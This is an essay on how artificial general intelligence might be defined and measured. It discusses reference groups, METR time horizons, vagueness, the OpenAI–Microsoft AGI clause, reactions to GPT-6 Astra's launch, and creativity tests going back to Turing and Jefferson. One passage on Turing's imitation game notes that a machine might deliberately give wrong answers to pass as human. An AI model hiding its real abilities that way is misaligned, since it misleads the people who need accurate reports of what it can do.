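According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average if every logically possible problem has the same weight. For each possible world in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks off, so a learner that expects patterns to continue loses as much in the second world as it gains in the first. By that standard, nothing could be generally intelligent. Chollet therefore defines generality by the range of tasks within human experience, and he regards it as a spectrum.

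LeCun's claim does not undermine the main definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of paid work, and Legg defines it in terms of the things people can typically do. A machine could meet both definitions and still be unable to cope with a scrambled optic nerve. LeCun accepts that there may be such a thing as human-level AI, so he objects mainly to the word "general". But he does refute the idea that a machine with human abilities could therefore learn anything.

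Yampolskiy agrees with LeCun that people are not general intelligences, but he keeps the term "AGI" for a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn. One example is telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. This definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence. It is consistent, but it leaves no name for the kind of machine that most people in this debate are arguing about.

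Hassabis's claim about what brains could learn in principle has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument, because a child doesn't have unlimited time. But people can use tools. An engineer could probably write a program to detect which fibres tended to fire together, work out which had been neighbours and put the signal back in order. Whether people can solve LeCun's problem therefore depends on the resources we allow them. Yampolskiy's claims about human limits concern people without computers.

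### Which people?

A standard based on human abilities has to specify which humans it means. Yampolskiy imagines a company announcing a human-level AI that then fails to multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people would fail too. This is a good defence if the AI is being compared with typical adults, but not if it is being compared with accountants.

Imagine a system that scores 80 for drafting contracts, 75 for diagnosing rashes and 85 for planning cheap meals. To pass, it has to match the reference group on all three:

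| Reference group | Contracts | Rashes | Meals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 20 | 25 | 75 | Pass |
| Typical skilled worker in each field | 75 | 70 | 80 | Pass |
| Best specialist in each field | 95 | 96 | 94 | Fail |
| All of humanity, working together | 98 | 99 | 97 | Fail |

The last group is a harder comparison than it looks, because people working together can do things no specialist can do alone, such as building an airliner. Yampolskiy thought that a single agent combining all the AI programs of 2020 would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

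The groups rank in a clear order, from easiest to hardest to match, only while the tasks stay the same. Suppose we add the test of what pictures imply, on which ordinary people score 93 per cent, and give the imaginary system GPT-6 Astra's score of 54. The system then fails even the comparison with typical adults, although it still drafts contracts better than a typical lawyer. An examiner who compared it only with skilled workers, on the work they are paid for, might miss this failure.

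"Skilled worker" is also ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hires professionals to attempt the same tasks as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but start each task with little background, as a new employee or freelance contractor would. Epoch AI instead gave six models some of its own work and judged them by the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met it, even though the two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A model could easily match a skilled newcomer and still be worse than a colleague who knows the project.

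### General for how long?

A definition can also specify a length of time. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to be good at tasks such as recognising objects, while a one-month AGI would have to carry out substantial projects. Each value of t sets a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, and the values form a scale.

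METR measures something similar over a much narrower range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define an AI's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the AI completes in half its attempts. When the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than people. METR times professionals on the tasks, runs the AI six times on each one and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

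These horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

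The horizon drops sharply if the AI has to be more reliable. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's curve has roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply that β is about 0.8. If the curve held all the way up, its horizon at 99 per cent success would be about half a minute.

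That last figure isn't a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The 80 per cent figure also partly reflects the shape of the curve. METR (2026) notes that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80 per cent horizon.

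Demanding 80 per cent success can also be unfair, since people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures how long a task can be before the AI becomes less reliable than METR's human testers. Horizons measured this way have risen much more steeply. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), accounting for people's failed attempts raises METR's ordinary horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The choice of testers could matter even more. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

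The choice of tasks makes a difference even within software. When METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

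The results are much worse on work that is less clearly specified. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80 per cent horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from the AI companies' own research work. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

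Astra's working week therefore doesn't make it a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, which requires beating experts at most cognitive tasks. METR expects an AI's time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so any single value of t for Astra would depend heavily on which work the examiners included.

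## Drawing a line through a vague boundary

Examiners who agreed on the tasks, the weights and the reference group would still have to choose a pass mark. If they chose 90 out of 100, someone could ask what was wrong with 89. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases that more information wouldn't settle. "Tall" is vague because we can know a man's height to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall.

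### The heap paradox

The standard puzzle about vagueness goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Ten thousand grains of sand piled together make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998, and after enough steps we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument works for AGI. Developers often save copies of a model while they train it. Imagine 10,000 saved copies, each very slightly better than the one before. The first produces gibberish, and the last does every cognitive task as well as the best human.

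1. The first copy is not an AGI.
2. If one copy is not an AGI, the next isn't either, because the improvement is too small to matter.
3. So the last copy is not an AGI.

Deutsch and Ruthenis can reject premise 2. They think a particular ability or mechanism makes a system generally intelligent, so the premise fails at the first copy that has it. The puzzle is harder for people who define AGI by what a system can do. They would call the last copy an AGI, but they can't point to a copy where anything important changed.

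Philosophers have three main responses to the puzzle. To see what they imply, suppose an AGI has to pass "most" of ten tasks, reasonable people could set the requirement anywhere from six passes to ten, and a model passes eight.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the way people use a vague word gives it an exact boundary, but in such a complicated way that nobody can work out where it is. On this view, the model with eight passes either is an AGI or isn't, and we can't know which. Unlike Deutsch's threshold, which depends on what is in the machine, this one depends on the meaning of a word, so taking the machine apart would not reveal it. It is hard to believe that a few decades of careless talk have given "AGI" an exact boundary. Williamson's main defence is that the alternatives require changes to standard logic or to our idea of truth, which he thinks are worse than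 admitting ignorance.

Other philosophers, following Kit Fine, say there is no fact of the matter about borderline cases. They count a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the vague word exact, and as false if it is false on every one. The model with eight passes is an AGI if the requirement is six, seven or eight, but not if it is nine or ten, so "this model is an AGI" is neither true nor false. Oddly, on this view it is true that AGI begins at some particular number of passes, since every exact rule supplies one, but it is not true of any particular number that AGI begins there.

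A third group holds that truth comes in degrees, so that calling the model an AGI might be 0.6 true. They can explain the paradox by supposing that the truth of "this copy is an AGI" rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the row of copies. Under a common rule, "if A, then B" falls short of full truth only by the amount that B is less true than A, so each step of premise 2 is about 0.9999 true. No single step looks wrong, but the small losses add up over 9,999 steps to a false conclusion.

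Degrees of truth can give the wrong result when we compare models. Suppose model B is better than model A at everything, and it is 0.5 true that A is an AGI and 0.6 true that B is. The statement "A is an AGI and B is not" should not be even partly true. But the usual rule gives an "and" statement the value of its less true half, which here is "B is not an AGI", at 0.4. Fine's approach makes the whole statement false, because every exact rule that counts A as an AGI also counts B as one.

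The graded view is about the ability and these three responses are about the word, so someone can think that general intelligence comes in degrees without thinking that truth does. Height comes in degrees, for example, but Williamson still believes that an exact line separates tall people from the rest.

### Los Angeles to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no exact edge, but a driver leaving Los Angeles knows where it is. The passengers start to argue about whether they have arrived only when they get close. For example, Gilroy, about eighty miles from San Francisco, is in one of the nine counties that regional planners count as the Bay Area, but many people in San Francisco wouldn't consider it part of the region.

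If Irving is right, we should expect the current disagreement about AGI, because AI is approaching a vague boundary. Others think the disagreement shows that there was never anything to reach. Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Even Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

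Older systems offer one way to choose between these explanations. Hardly anyone thought that Deep Blue or AlphaGo, which could only play a board game, was an AGI. Serious disagreement began with systems that could do a bit of everything. If the concept had always been incoherent, people should have had just as much trouble applying it to the older programs. Disagreement about a concept also isn't necessarily a defect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to stop treating AGI as their goal, point out that some scholars consider disputes over the meaning of "privacy" desirable because they let the concept adapt to new technology. They object to AGI because researchers who leave it unspecified end up making claims that nobody can refute.

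But the history also fits another explanation, that people were using "AGI" for different concepts. Those who used the term in 2015 may have agreed that AlphaGo wasn't AGI only because it was so far from anything any of them meant. The forgetful office system described earlier is an AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Legg's definition. Deciding more carefully where "most" begins wouldn't remove that difference, so the system isn't a borderline case of a single concept. Musser writes that by some older definitions we reached AGI several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. That seems to describe several concepts rather than one with a vague boundary.

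So Irving's comparison answers the charge that "AGI" is incoherent, but it overstates how solid the earlier agreement was. A term with several meanings can still be coherent, just as San Francisco and Sacramento are both real places. The charge does hold for one sense of the term, success at every logically possible problem, because the "no free lunch" theorem rules that out for any system.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

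People can keep arguing about whether AGI has arrived, but a company that has to share its revenue until then needs to know when it may stop paying. For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that depended on AGI, and they changed the test for it more than once.

The agreement began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies", under a licence that would not cover AGI. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to OpenAI's nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition of AGI, like the charter's, depends on outperforming people at "most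 economically valuable work".

That wording may suit a mission statement, but a court would have to guess what "most" means. OpenAI dealt with this problem by specifying who would decide. By 2023, the six members of its nonprofit board were to determine when the company had attained AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that this was "unusual" for a board but that he saw no legal obstacle. The arrangement let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights under their contract by applying a vague term, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

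A numerical threshold would remove much of that discretion, and the companies apparently agreed on one. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies' announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't mention this figure.

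A profit target is far more exact than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure general intelligence. A narrow program that designed very good drugs might reach it, and a true AGI might miss it if four competitors had equally good systems and drove prices down. The target also depended on what OpenAI had promised its investors, so new terms could have changed it without any change in the technology. And since the test was the ability to generate the profits, someone would still have had to estimate future profits.

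In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new agreement also made less depend on that decision, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But the revenue share would still end when the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

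The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. An independent panel is fairer than a board with an interest in the answer, but it would have had the same difficulty with a borderline system. If Williamson is right, there would have been a fact about whether the system was AGI, but the panel could not have discovered it. If there is no such fact, the panel's ruling would have been a choice, and the selection of its members might have mattered as much as the evidence. People who believe in degrees of truth might have preferred a contract in which the payments shrank as the systems improved, since revenue sharing does not require a single cut-off.

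In February 2026 a joint statement with Microsoft, published by OpenAI (2026), said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April the companies announced replacements for the terms that had depended on them (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is dead. The companies did not say so outright, but his conclusion is hard to avoid because the licence and the payments both have fixed end dates.

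A date works well in a contract because the parties don't need a panel to determine whether 2032 has ended. The October agreement already contained a similar substitute. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure. Institutions need a line somewhere, but they can often base it on something other than the vague property that worries them, at some loss of accuracy. The clause was originally meant to keep Microsoft from controlling an AGI, but a date in 2030 applies whether or not OpenAI has built one by then.

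The new terms also reduced the financial consequences of talking about AGI. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have started a process that could end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. By September, nothing in the published terms depended on what OpenAI's president said about AGI.

### September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Information Age reports. He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The word "era" is convenient when a boundary is vague, because nobody expects an era to have an exact first day. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets the remark as a historical claim rather than a measurement. He notes that the first smartphone began the smartphone era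 without having every feature of today's phones. He himself calls Astra "proto-AGI".

Brockman was less guarded in an interview that AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang's statement that "AGI has arrived" describes an event. He heads a company that sells chips to AI developers and is a major partner of OpenAI. Both men's interests are a good reason to look at the evidence separately from their statements, though they don't make either man wrong.

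AGI Society did this by listing the tests that researchers have proposed and looking for Astra's results on each. The tests differ widely. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to hold a conversation that could pass for a person's. The coffee test requires it to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage more recently proposed a list of ten tasks. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a program must produce something its designers cannot explain.

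Astra has plenty of results on newer tests:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's adapter | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | The same games | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work by typed commands | 57.9% |
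| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating workplace tasks | 41.4% |

The percentages in this table don't share a scale, so they can't be used to draw a line with Astra above it in mathematics and below it in automation. Very few people could solve even one of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so 97.6 per cent is far beyond ordinary competence. We can't tell from the score alone whether 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is better or worse than an office worker would do. Even with human results for every test, examiners would have to combine the uneven scores into one verdict.

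OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test made up of tasks from many paid occupations (EconoTimes, 2026). That result would have been the most relevant to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so it remains open whether Astra meets that definition. A good score wouldn't have settled the question, since doing selected tasks well is not the same as doing a job, but it would have been better evidence than a high score in unfamiliar games.

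Critics have emphasized the difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts the score OpenAI advertised with the lower one from the benchmark's own software, and adds that OpenAI revised five other published metrics after the launch. The higher score is still legitimate. OpenAI's adapter let Astra keep its earlier reasoning, as people normally do. The gain didn't simply come from more computation, since ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the standard run and $19,000 on the run with the adapter. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. The foundation also said, according to Information Age, that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

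OpenAI also announced a solution that week to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Abilities spread over several systems don't add up to one general system unless somebody connects them, so finding the proof shouldn't be counted among Astra's abilities.

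Later scores have not brought agreement closer. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, again only with the special setup. In the foundation's own competition, the research group Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an open-source program that can run offline. This is higher than Astra's standard score in September, although the conditions differed. Nobody seems to be claiming that Tufa Labs has built an AGI, so people who took Astra's score as a sign of general intelligence were evidently also counting Astra's other abilities.

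Experts who reject Brockman's claim give different reasons. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. As with his prediction about eight-year-olds, Walsh is arguing that Astra falls short of a demanding standard, an objection that better results could overcome.

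Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the standards used to define AGI. Deciding which work is "economically valuable" involves a value judgement, she says, and "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to support that judgement. But if she is right, no definition or measure can support the judgement that Astra hasn't achieved AGI either. Her argument is a reason to leave the question unanswered until someone makes it precise, even if Astra's scores improve.

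By late November people were again announcing that AI had crossed a threshold. After a run of AI results in mathematics, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It also said that the world was not yet in a "post-human Singularity" and that human researchers still set the agenda. It did not specify which threshold it meant, which makes "clearly" harder to accept.

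### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that all this attention to the moment of arrival is a mistake. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) can be summarised in four steps:

1. A milestone should mark a point at which something important changes, such as the economy or the level of danger.
2. New abilities change the economy only as organisations build products around them and reorganise their work, which usually takes decades.
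3. The danger from a system depends heavily on how much power people give it, and not only on what it can do.
4. So no level of ability will bring sudden effects by itself, and an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

"AGI Is Not a Milestone" contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who saw the first test knew that the bomb had worked, and it changed the military balance almost at once. We can't use a definition of AGI based on ability to predict when its effects will come, and we can apply a definition based on effects only after they have happened. Some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model an AGI in April 2025, but the economy didn't change much.

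This argument holds whether or not the boundary of AGI is vague. Even with a sharp boundary, AGI could fail to be a milestone if nothing much happened when a system crossed it. A vague boundary can also matter a great deal, as the one between childhood and adulthood does. No one can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but whether someone is five or thirty affects nearly everything about how we treat them.

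The second step is the most doubtful. It is convincing for hospitals, where a new system has to get through procurement, training and regulation before it helps a patient. It is much weaker in fields where answers can be used almost immediately. In mathematics, a checked proof is useful as soon as other mathematicians can read it. AI research may be similar, because the laboratory that builds a system can start using it the same day. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year, and that AI is already speeding up research in a way that might be self-reinforcing. If that happens, the effects could be sudden even while most offices are still learning to use older models.

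Still, the important ability in that scenario is doing AI research, and a system could have it without being able to judge whether a bookcase has room for more books. OpenAI has adopted such a target. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, but waiting until then to define the goal loses much of the advantage of having a specific one.

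People who find the idea of AGI useful can reply that planning seldom requires an exact line. People save for old age even though nobody knows what day it begins. Irving's driver can fill the tank and book a hotel before deciding whether Gilroy counts. A government could also train more inspectors, or work out how to support people who lose their jobs, without deciding whether Astra or some model of 2028 will be the first AGI. This reply seems right about preparation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't really contradict it, since they mostly object to the idea that everything changes when AGI arrives.

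The reply doesn't help with rules that take effect when AGI arrives. Pei Wang told Scientific American that building a regulation to fit all of the definitions is "simply impossible". Lawmakers can avoid the problem by tying each duty to the ability that makes it necessary. A rule about automated hacking would then apply to any system that can break into computers, even if it plays card games badly. Bauschard recommends something similar for schools. A system can make homework essays useless as a test of what pupils have learned without being an AGI, so teachers have no reason to wait until it is settled whether Astra is one.

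## Whether AGI must include great creative work

In 1949, a year after engineers in Manchester ran the first stored-program computer, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attacked the idea of a thinking machine in a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by "the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it.

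Jefferson wanted a poem with a feeling behind it, but a machine might write a fine sonnet without feeling anything, and many people who feel deeply write bad ones. The main definitions of AGI leave aside consciousness, and feeling with it, but people still ask for the ability to write a good poem. In *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, a literary critic who had been trying OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wonders whether anyone can declare AGI before an AI writes "an actually good poem".

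Alan Turing, who was then working on the Manchester computer, answered Jefferson in *The Times*. "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets," he said, according to *Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*, though he added that another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. Jefferson retold the joke in 1960, in a postscript that Garrison, Morton and Norman quote in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. Something like this has since happened. The critic gave an AI-written "Paradise Lost" to a chatbot set up to analyse poems, and the chatbot rated it as highly as a poem by Emily Dickinson, though the critic thought it was a patchwork of clichés.

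### A sonnet on the Forth Bridge

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives sample questions and answers from the imitation game, in which the respondent may be a person or a machine. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute the respondent answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Given a chess problem, the respondent takes fifteen seconds to find checkmate.

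Turing doesn't say whether this respondent is the machine or the person. Plenty of people would refuse to write the sonnet, and most who tried would write a bad one, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. An examiner who excuses a person from writing good poetry should excuse a machine too, at least if the test is whether it can do what people ordinarily do.

In the sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper, the respondent declines to write a sonnet. This doesn't show that Turing thought machines couldn't write poetry. The imitation game rewards a machine for passing as a person, so one that could write superb sonnets might still decline. Turing similarly expected a machine to get some sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

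Turing answers Jefferson directly with a second dialogue, in which the witness has already written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would be as good, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the jolly hero of Dickens's first novel, would hardly mind the comparison. The witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing modelled this dialogue on the oral examinations that teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion".

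This dialogue tests a much more common ability than writing good sonnets. Many people who could never have written Shakespeare's line can explain why "winter's" would spoil it. Ordinary competence therefore seems to include some understanding of poetry, but not the ability to write it well.

### A person or the species?

The refusal to write about the bridge suggests an argument that creative excellence is a higher standard than AGI:

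1. An AGI has to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.
2. Very few people can write a great poem.
3. So a machine can be an AGI without being able to write one.

The conclusion follows, so someone who dislikes it has to reject the first premise. The opposing argument starts from human intelligence as a kind:

1. An AGI is a machine with the general intelligence that human beings have.
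2. Human intelligence includes whatever allowed Mozart to write his operas and Einstein to discover general relativity.
3. So a machine without that ability lacks part of general intelligence.

The first argument compares the machine with a typical person, and the second compares it with humanity as a whole. Humanity can compose great operas, but the typical person can't, just as "human beings can run a hundred metres in under ten seconds" is true of the species and false of almost everyone in it.

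The combined achievements of humanity are a strange standard for a single machine, because no person has ever matched them. Mozart contributed nothing to physics, and Einstein played music only as an amateur. A machine that could do the work of both would have a combination of abilities that no human has had, even if it surpassed neither man in his own field.

Someone who prefers the species as the standard could reply that Mozart and Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else. Deutsch, who thinks that all people are universal explainers, would say that a bus driver has the ability that produced general relativity but has used it for other things. If so, an AGI needs that ability too. But a machine, like the bus driver, could have it without ever producing anything like relativity. If most people lack the ability, then general intelligence doesn't require it. Either way, a machine's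 failure to produce great work can't show that it is not an AGI.

The second argument is stronger as a point about large numbers. People vary, and if one in ten million has an exceptional talent, a world of eight billion contains eight hundred such people. Eight billion copies of one machine of typical ability might contain none. This is a good reason to compare machines with the whole species when asking whether they could take over the sciences and the arts. The comparison is less relevant to whether one machine belongs in the same category as an ordinary person.

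Legg uses two terms because he needs both comparisons. In the Google DeepMind interview, he describes minimal AGI as a "historical point in time" at which AI systems come to belong in a similar category to us, but says reaching it won't necessarily revolutionise the world. In December 2025 he guessed that it was about two years away, though he said it could be one or five. Since 2009 he has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI, though he gave no particular reason for the length of the gap. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

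Legg's lower standard still includes some poetry. He imagines that in a few years people will find it obvious that an AI is generally intelligent if it can write poetry, learn a card game they have just made up and plan a holiday. A typical person can write a verse for a birthday card, so an AGI should be able to as well. But if writing a birthday verse and writing a great poem are the same task at different levels of skill, they differ only in performance, and minimal AGI requires only typical performance. Anyone who argues that great poetry is a matter of generality would have to show that it depends on a separate ability, which the writer of birthday verses lacks or never uses.

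Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark could mean either of these things. His other complaint, that it only does what he could do, is an odd reason not to call it AGI. Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and has spent decades building AI systems, so a machine that can do his work is well above the typical adult, at least at that work. He also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", so perhaps he sees no reason to define AGI by it. But then he needs another standard for how much creativity is enough, and if it is more than most people have, he needs to explain why they count as generally intelligent.

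### New to whom?

The question is hard partly because "creative" can describe both Einstein and a cook who finds a substitute for eggs. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls psychologically creative, from ideas that nobody has had before, which are historically creative as well. A girl who works out for herself that two odd numbers always add up to an even number is psychologically creative, but only the first person to notice this was also historically creative.

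Ordinary people are creative in the first sense all the time. The cook tries mashed banana, and a tired parent makes up a story about a badger who is afraid of the dark. A machine that could never do such things would fail at something people can typically do, so even minimal AGI requires some creativity, though not ideas that are new to history.

An idea isn't worth much just because nobody has had it before. Fifty words picked at random from a dictionary will almost certainly form a new sequence, but nobody will want to read it. People admire great poets and scientists because their new ideas are also very good.

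It is harder to tell what is new to a language model. We can often be fairly sure that the girl hadn't read about odd numbers, but a model has learned from so much text that a striking metaphor it produces may come from some forgotten blog. Turing raised a similar doubt about people. In reply to the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new", he asked who could be certain that his own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a machine have no sources at all, a test Shakespeare would fail, since he took most of his plots from other writers. The reply is weaker when someone suspects that a particular line is a copy, because they can look for the original.

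Burnell and colleagues considered including creativity as a faculty in their framework for Google DeepMind but decided against it. They start from the common view that a creative product must be both novel and of high quality. They say that quality is highly subjective, varies between fields and is especially hard to judge in something entirely new. They also suggest that novelty and quality may be general features of intelligent behaviour. If that is right, the cook's banana is an example of problem solving, and a separate score for creativity would count the same ability twice.

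They would still test some of what goes into creative work. Executive functions include the ability to generate a wide variety of distinct ideas, and the framework also covers knowledge of the world and problem solving. This seems a sensible way to measure ordinary creativity, but it would not be good at identifying a great poet, because many knowledgeable people with plenty of ideas write dull poems.

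For this reason, the framework has a ceiling. The most impressive system that Burnell and colleagues discuss is a hypothetical one at the 99th percentile in every faculty. In a country with fifty million adults, half a million people are at or above the 99th percentile for any one faculty, but such a country rarely has even a dozen great poets. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that such a system would need further scrutiny. The framework's tests therefore suit minimal AGI much better than full AGI. To establish full AGI, examiners would probably have to judge the symphonies and theories that the system produces.

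### Could a machine invent Go?

Some people have proposed doing that for scientific ideas. At a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, which Turing and Jefferson both attended, the mathematician Max Newman said that the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. Gödel had shown that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the seminar notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman argued that a machine could easily apply Gödel's method once someone had stated it as a rule, but that arriving at the method seemed to need "an original set of syntheses".

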